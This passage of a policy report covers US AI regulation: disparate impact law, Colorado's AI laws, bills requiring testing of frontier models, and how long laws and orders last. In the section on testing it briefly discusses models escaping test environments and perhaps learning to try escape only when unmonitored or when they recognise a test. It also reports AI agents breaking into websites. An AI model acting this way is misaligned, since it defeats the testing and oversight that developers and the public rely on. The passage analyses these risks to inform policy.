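The order's DEI example is part of an older argument about discrimination. American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without good reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991.

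Suppose a hiring model passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that federal guidelines have used since 1978 as a warning sign. The employer must then show that the model's criteria are related to the job and necessary. Even if the employer does, an applicant can win by identifying an alternative that works as well and produces a smaller gap.

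The employer could raise the ratio to 80% by lowering the passing score for women until 40 of every 100 pass, but the 1991 law forbids separate passing scores on employment tests. A lawful fix would have to apply the same model to everyone, perhaps one that predicts something closer to good work. The maker of the hospital risk score fixed it in a similar way.

Progressives value disparate impact law because it covers unintended harm. Conservatives object that it pushes employers to adjust their methods until the group totals look right, which they regard as discrimination in itself. They may object even to a fix that never mentions race, if an employer chose it for its effect on racial totals. More measurement doesn't settle this disagreement, and the COMPAS dispute showed that equalizing one measure can unbalance another.

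Progressives and conservatives have both objected to how image generators depict people. Early generators tended to draw white men when users asked for a picture of an executive, which progressives criticized. Google tuned its Gemini model to show a wider range of people, and in February 2024 the model produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google apologized and stopped it from generating images of people for several months. Conservatives objected to the tuning, and the 2025 order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

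The federal government has since taken the conservative side. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations applying the doctrine to organizations that receive federal money. Neither step could repeal the 1991 law, so workers can still sue private employers over disparate impact. But few rejected applicants can gather the statistics for such a case, because an employer rarely tells them how a model scored the other applicants.

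### Colorado's law, passed and replaced

Colorado had tried to make companies look for these disparities themselves. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, applied to AI used in important decisions about jobs, schooling, housing and health care. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes the law's main duty as reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," supported by documentation and assessments of each system's impact. The law covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment.

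Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the state's AI discrimination law in May 2024 with reservations. He noted that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent," and he asked legislators to reconsider. Legislators could not agree on a revision at a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026.

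Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws made a harsher version of Polis's objection, warning that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. Accuracy and equal effects do sometimes conflict. If a lender's model correctly predicts that one group will repay less often, equalizing approvals means ignoring part of the prediction. But assessing unequal effects can also lead to a more accurate model. In the case of the hospital score, an assessment would have exposed an error, and correcting it would have improved the prediction of patients' needs.

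In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn Colorado's 2024 law, and Mills reports that the suit led to a suspension of enforcement. On May 14 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the law. A federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Colorado's new AI law retreats considerably on discrimination, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a refinement. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), summarizes the new duties. Companies must tell people before using an automated system in an important decision. Anyone who gets an unfavorable result must receive a plain explanation within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review." If a court finds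 discrimination under the state's other laws, the system's developer and the company that used it share liability according to fault. The new duties help individuals challenge a decision, but someone who sees only their own file and result can't detect a pattern across thousands of applicants.

Like the state laws on health insurers' use of AI, the surviving provisions call for human review but set no standard for the results. Only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

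How much the law covers depends on when a system "materially influences" a decision. Suppose software ranks 500 job applications and a manager reads the top 50. The manager makes every final choice but never sees the other 450. The attorney general's office asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold for such cases.

Business and consumer groups still disagree about how strict the rules should be. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this policy would not bind later decisions. EPIC, the Consumer Federation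 of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules at the same hearing. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that, as of November 20, companies still had to comply by January 1, 2027.

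## Testing requirements for the most capable AI models, 2023 to 2026

Colorado's new law helps people whom an algorithm has already turned down. The harms lawmakers fear most from *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time, could affect people who never used one, and the worst have not happened. For example, a model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control. Lawmakers in both parties want someone to test for these dangers in advance. Three states have passed laws that require some disclosure about the safety of frontier models. Congress has not, although a Republican and a Democratic senator have agreed on a mandatory federal program since September 2025.

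### What a test can show

Testers usually try to get a model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions. They may ask it expert questions about growing viruses, tell it to break into a practice computer network, or give it a reason to deceive its operators and watch what it does. The score is a proxy for the danger, much as arrests are a proxy for crimes. A model can answer every question about viruses and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. It can also fail a test and later succeed when a user gives it better tools.

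Once developers train a model to score well on a test, the test becomes a proxy target. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the example of models that break out of the closed environments where companies test them. Developers can train a model against the escapes they detect, and will then see fewer. The model may have stopped trying to escape, or it may have learned to try only when it isn't being monitored, and developers would see the same behavior in either case.

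Laws also need a rule for deciding which models they cover, and most use the amount of computing that went into training. The usual threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of numerical settings in the model and $D$ the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 1 trillion settings and 17 trillion fragments comes to $1.02 \times 10^{26}$, just over the line. A company knows these numbers before it starts training, so the rule is easy to administer. But it measures effort, not danger. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a company could match that model two years later with a ninth of the computing, and the law would no longer apply.

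Grave failures may also be too rare to show up in a test. If a model fails with probability $q$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. If no run fails, testers can say with 95% confidence only that $q$ is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 runs without a failure, that limit is 0.03%, so a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can recognize a test.

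If officials had the power to block dangerous models, nobody would learn what a blocked model would have done after release. As with bail decisions, nobody could then tell from the record whether the officials were right.

Finally, developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, partly because they use the newest ones internally before releasing them. In July 2026, an AI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. The public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, and the attacker's side gave its account five days later.

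### A federal order and a California veto

President Biden tried to narrow this gap in October 2023 with an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share their safety test results. The order set no standard that models had to meet and gave nobody the power to stop a release. His administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI was publicly calling for licenses for powerful models at the time.

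Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security. It continued to test models with developers who agreed to take part, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes it as the government's "voluntary testing ground."

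California had meanwhile tried to write a stricter rule. Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a disaster. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

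Newsom's criticism of the proxy was sound, but the law he signed a year later uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold. That law requires much less of the companies above the threshold, which probably mattered more in his decision to sign it.

### Ninety-nine senators against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for 10 years. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition grew only after that vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Republican from Georgia, said she had not known the provision was there and would have voted no if she had.

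The opponents soon included the left-wing senators Edward Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote that they supported American dominance in AI but could not give up the power to protect their citizens.

The provision's opponents had different reasons. Greene thought it violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted light regulation but had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI, and her legislature would not meet again for two years. Bannon didn't trust technology companies to go a decade without rules. Others worried about jobs or copyright.

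The moratorium's opponents only had to agree that states should keep a power they already had. A conservative in Texas and a progressive in California could each expect their own legislature to write a law they would like. Teachers' unions and conservatives had likewise ended the federal push for teacher ratings by agreeing to leave the decision to states. The moratorium offered its opponents almost nothing in exchange, because it would have blocked state laws without setting a federal standard.

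Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort to pass it, negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed the provision, and Republican leaders did not have the votes to keep it. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strike it, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

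The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so even Cruz, who had fought for the provision, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. And not all the rebels objected to federal control. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Blackburn later proposed a single federal rulebook for AI, with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities."

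Mitchell describes a struggle on the right between technology investors on one side and populists, family advocates and people worried about China on the other. The religious case for restraint is about more than children's safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies argues that Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom religious communities have built up over centuries and should not be left to answer moral questions alone. Passing a safety test would not answer most of the objections of people who think this way, because a machine that never malfunctions could still take over work or friendships that they believe belong to human beings. But they don't all want AI to slow down. Ministers who wrote to the White House in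 May 2025 wanted it to accelerate "responsibly."

Populists add an economic argument. Bannon says people in their twenties need entry-level jobs to get into a profession, and that AI is blocking their way. Joe Allen, who works with him, wants states to "throw sand in the gears." They therefore have a reason to value state power whatever a federal test might find.

### What three states require

California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document explaining how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who warn of danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar rules. Its sponsors included Alex Bores, the Assembly member who also wanted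 limits on health insurers' use of AI. Illinois adopted similar rules in 2026 and added yearly outside audits.

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of danger for a model. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) finds that a company can comply with California's law by writing little of substance under the required headings, and gives xAI's short, general framework as an example. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, but Bullock doubts that a state agency could police California software companies as closely as the federal government could.

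In Illinois, the company pays the auditor, and the law requires only that audits follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them as little trouble as possible. Outsiders therefore learn somewhat more under the state laws, but they still depend on what a company chooses to test and how frankly it describes the results.

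### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who co-wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, proposed a federal testing program in September 2025. Under their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), the Energy Department would test every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The department, which already runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, could ask for a model's code, training data and numerical settings. A developer who refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

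The bill has no pass mark, so a company that took part and handed over its materials could release a model even if the tests went badly. The program is meant to give Congress data, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licenses. It would also have to develop options for handling artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not address state laws, so it would not settle the argument over the moratorium.

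Its list of "adverse AI incidents" addresses concerns from every part of the coalition: weapons for foreign enemies, loss of control, threats to power grids and other infrastructure, and the "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. A populist and a union leader can both find their concerns in the list without agreeing on what caused the erosion.

The bill's definitions are very broad. Its definition of a loss of control covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would seem to include a chatbot that writes six paragraphs when asked for five. This matters little while officials are only collecting data, but if Congress later used the same definitions to decide which models companies may release, officials would have enormous discretion. Because the testing would be classified, the public might learn little about how they used that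 discretion.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

The Trump administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at cyberattacks than any earlier one. In early June Trump signed an order for voluntary government reviews of new models before release. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these reviews as lasting 30 days. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials improvised with a law written for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

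Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had by then published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte accepted federal duties for developers, and Trahan accepted three years of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake." DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. A statement in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers."

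The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of a model. Bullock points out that no earlier federal statute uses this phrase, so nobody could be sure how many laws it would override. Bullock would have accepted federal rules on transparency and audits that replaced only the state rules on the same subjects.

The sponsors moved toward this position in July, when they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the preemption clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and preserves laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors. But the new clause had no end date, and according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, nothing in the bill would restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal duties.

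The bill sorts developers who pass the $10^{26}$ mark into tiers.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company's safety measures continuously |

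The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* stresses this difference in its case for the bill. About five companies would need a verifier. Each would choose and pay its own, as in Illinois, but the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or approved inadequate safeguards.

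The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of $100 million and approves the safeguards. One who puts it at 1 in 100 calculates $10 billion and rejects them. Since nobody has observed such a disaster, neither could prove the other wrong, and the company would have good reason to hire the verifier with the lower estimate.

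The Commerce secretary would be the only federal official who could stop or restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, and would first have to find in writing that the risk was imminent. A catastrophe meant a single incident that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The order could cover a model that the company used only internally. It would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

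| | S. 2938 (September 2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | The Energy Department | The developer, with private auditors and licensed verifiers |
| What triggers the duties | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | The Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
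| State frontier laws | Not mentioned | Overridden |

The limits on the secretary's power could appeal to both parties, since neither knows who will hold the office next. But the program itself would be weak. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the official running it would need no Senate confirmation and would have no budget and no power to subpoena documents. A verifier who saw an imminent catastrophe would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act. The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock.

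### The warnings of September

In the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into public websites. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal said the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. They wanted an immediate vote on S. 2938.

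Twenty organizations sent Senate leaders a joint letter on September 16, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signers included Public Citizen and Common Cause from the left, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports, and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. They asked for safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations that companies could not refuse, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

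By this point the allies shared much more than the moratorium's opponents had. They cited the same incidents and whistleblowers, and they named the same flaw, that neither the public nor lawmakers have "meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. They also wanted their demands enacted, and those demands go well beyond a call for responsible AI. But no union or church signed the letter, and few conservative groups did. The letter names no agency, threshold or penalty and does not mention liability.

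Progressives' own reason to distrust company testing is that the people running the tests profit from a quick release. Sanders wanted to go further than testing and ban superintelligence. Some critics on the economic left doubt the predicted catastrophes altogether. Roger McNamee, a technology investor turned critic, told Woolf that companies talk about doom because they need to raise trillions of dollars and must make their product seem revolutionary. He thinks the real danger is mass unemployment. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have no reason to look for that, and the sponsors left the June draft's sections on workers out of the July bill.

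### Who should run the tests

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. No text appeared, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes the terms that Senate aides described to Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would override state laws.

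The main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz later said he wanted "independent judges." Both choices are defensible. Government experts have access to secrets about nuclear and biological weapons and do not need a company's business. Private testers can pay higher salaries and may know more about how models deceive their operators. An aide to Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed dividing the work according to these strengths. Cantwell was not part of the talks and had publicly expressed doubts about them, as Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

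OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that existing institutions are not ready for the result. A company that expects this has a legitimate reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, because otherwise the most careful developer falls behind. The plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a company could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline. With a 30-day deadline, for example, a company could release a model halfway through a 60-day evaluation. The paper also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors when only about five companies build frontier models.

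Yandle's bootleggers, who support regulation because they profit from it, look for details like a test that cannot stop a release. On the other side of the argument, technology companies and figures, including OpenAI founder Greg Brockman, pledged $200 million in 2025 to two political groups opposing AI skeptics.

The allies also disagree about liability, though less visibly because fewer of them discuss it. If developers had to pay for severe harms, they would have a reason to test thoroughly even when nobody was inspecting them. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability as the backstop that makes the other duties effective. A developer can answer that it cannot foresee every use of a general model, and that the threat of unlimited damages would favor the companies that can afford the most lawyers.

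Supporters of a national rule that would preempt state laws argue that a company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's law can end up applying to everyone. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has been stalled for years while states acted. Both claims are true. A good federal law would probably work better than three state laws, but states would be giving up laws they already have for one that a hostile administration could decline to enforce.

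### The case against a mandate

On September 14, Trump wrote on his social media site that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX." He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that China's president had just promised not to stand in the way of AI, and that Google was planning a massive plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

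The argument about competition applies even if the danger is real. If American developers wait months for approval while Chinese ones do not, a government that tests for fewer dangers may end up with the most capable models. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned against smothering American innovation and let the House leave for six weeks without acting. Some conservatives who want oversight share the concern. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Mitchell that the country needs enough transparency to hold technology elites accountable, but not so much regulation that it loses to China.

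Opponents also fear *regulatory capture*, in which the biggest companies shape rules to suit themselves. A testing law that cost each company $40 million a year would take less than 1% of revenue from a company that brings in $5 billion, but 80% from one that brings in $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem by imposing the most expensive duties only on the largest companies. Verifiers and officials may still come from those companies and hope to return to them.

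John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought the Senate could quickly pass his bill requiring every covered AI system to have a "kill switch" controlled by its company, not the government (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Leaving control with companies avoided the dispute over official power. But a switch doesn't help if the company fails to notice that it should use it, or has a reason not to. Kennedy said a broader bill would be impossible before the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's or Sanders's.

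By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. In Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz blames the standstill on the lack of a bipartisan agreement, which he says frustrates him. The senators had agreed that some models might be too dangerous to release. They had not settled who would test the models or how much power the government would have, and a power to block releases cannot be defined without those two decisions.

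### The White House accord and the new Congress

That same day Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters report of December 3, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

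By avoiding the hard questions, the accord achieved in weeks what Congress had failed to do in three years. It needed no vote, left state laws alone and created no liability. An auditor's bad report will not by itself oblige a company to do anything. The president, who called the danger a hoax, has wide discretion over how firmly to press the companies, though in practice he may press hard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

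Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell could now become chair of the Commerce Committee. A month before the election, she published a plan for NIST to set standards and for the government and outside groups to test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary standards earlier in the year. Sanders has since declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause in developing advanced models, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

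Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that had been proposed by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | What a developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
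| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | Independent verifiers | Approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on AI research conducted without human involvement. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in this field, though the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

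None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues see this as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The lack of preemption may also reflect who is writing the bills. Obernolte, who had sought preemption for years, is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two of them are still talking. The only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills is Celeste Maloy of Utah, on the SAFE AI Act.

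All bills pending in this Congress will lapse on January 3, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. Democrats can reintroduce theirs, but they will need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Republicans who have negotiated most seriously so far, Obernolte and Cruz, both wanted a federal law that would replace state laws.

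## What predicts whether a law or order lasts

If the next Congress passes a testing law, later Congresses and presidents can repeal it, refuse to fund it or leave it unenforced. Political scientists have measured how often such things happen to federal programs, agencies, laws and presidential orders. They have found little evidence that bipartisan votes protect a law. A change of party in the White House is a clearer danger, at least to rules that a president can cancel alone.

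### Programs and agencies do end

The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that government programs seem to last forever because people notice survivors such as Social Security and forget the programs that disappeared. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. As Patashnik summarized their results, a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first 10 years. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programs would end or change form within a decade. The risk also depended on how far the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since the program began.

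Early research on agencies had the same survivorship bias. Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had closed, but he missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) reports that close to 60% of agencies created since 1946 had closed. But closing an agency doesn't always end its work. In 1999 the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and took over its functions.

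### What a new president undoes

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, yet presidents have left about three-quarters of all orders since 1937 in force, at least on paper. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations up to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Thrower expected orders to last longer if a president issued them under divided government, when the other party controls at least one chamber of Congress, because such orders should be more moderate. Thrower also expected orders based on a recent statute to last longer, and the data supported the theory. According to Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of unsigned study notes, the risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders issued under divided government and 30% lower for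 those based on a recent statute.

These estimates are less reliable than they look. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky found that the original data attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president. After they corrected the errors, divided government could appear to lengthen an order's life, shorten it or make no difference, depending on which other variables they included. Disagreement between the old president and the new one was the most robust predictor. They also note that a single order by Ronald Reagan in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the data. It canceled more than 360 orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive," so a revocation isn't always a political defeat.

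Lowande and Poznansky then asked whether presidents are less likely to revoke orders whose results are hard to undo. Among nearly 6,500 orders, presidents revoked 21% of those that did something hard to reverse, such as selling land or releasing secret documents, and 30% of the others. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher under a new president from the other party.

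In one of their cases, Barack Obama ordered local police in 2015 to return certain surplus military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received. The military had scrapped most of the returned equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard used the vehicles as targets. A published test result is similarly hard to take back because people have already read it, whereas a requirement to test future models is easy to cancel. President Biden's AI order, which consisted largely of such continuing duties, lasted less than 15 months.

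Averages that go back to 1937 probably understate the current risk to an executive order. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on changes to executive orders, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. In an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump says he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on the first day of his second term. The Washington Times (2026) reports that by January 2026 he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or about 64%. *Between Two Fires* also finds that presidents change fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or strong public disapproval, and in 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers.

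Statutes fared much better in the same year. Biden's infrastructure law and his $52.7 billion law to support computer chip factories both remained intact, although Trump had good reason to prefer his own policies. Repealing either law would have required votes in both chambers of Congress.

### Why votes from both parties are not enough

Statutes are harder to repeal than orders, but Congress often amends them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws written by diverse coalitions are less likely to keep their original form than those written by strong, unified coalitions. Congress was more likely to amend a law if it had passed under divided government or while the House and Senate were far apart ideologically.

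This seems to contradict Thrower's argument that divided government produces moderate and therefore lasting orders. The difference may be that a president who fears Congress can still write a coherent order alone, whereas a divided Congress has to combine conflicting demands, and each side may hope to reopen the bargain later. A unified majority can also work on protecting the law from future opponents. However, Congress sometimes amends a law to strengthen it rather than defeat it, and a testing law that nobody ever amended would soon be out of date.

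Events after a law passes may matter more to its survival than the original vote. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) compares reforms that built new supporters with reforms that didn't. Both parties supported the 1986 tax reform, which removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. But no organized group had much to gain from keeping the tax code simple, and Congress gradually added new breaks. Airline deregulation also had support from both parties, and it lasted. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines reorganized their businesses around competition. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding the agency and fighting the companies that had adapted.

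But a law can provide large benefits and still lose some of its main provisions. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of the most important parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some of them before they had taken effect. Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs," in which choices that help a bill pass can make it easier to undo. A late starting date is a plausible example, because it calms opponents during the vote but leaves nobody with benefits to defend until the date arrives. Colorado legislators postponed their state's first AI law and then replaced it before anyone had come to rely on it.

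### A power that the other side will inherit

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups who win power worry about losing it. A group can create an agency, but "it does not own what it creates," and its opponents may later control the agency or wreck it. Moe therefore expected winners to constrain officials with detailed rules, rigid procedures and a larger role for the courts, even though these make the agency worse at its job. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) sets out this argument before revising it. Opponents may also demand limits to weaken an agency. In one of Moe's examples, labor groups had to concede so much to business interests over the design of the federal workplace safety agency that the agency was severely weakened.

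The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a bill would let an official decide which AI models are too dangerous to release. The power is worth 10 to a group when its own side holds office and costs it 15 when the other side does, perhaps because an opponent's abuse would do more harm than a friend's decisions would do good. If the group expects to hold office a share $p$ of the time, the power is worth

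$$10p - 15(1-p) = 25p - 15,$$

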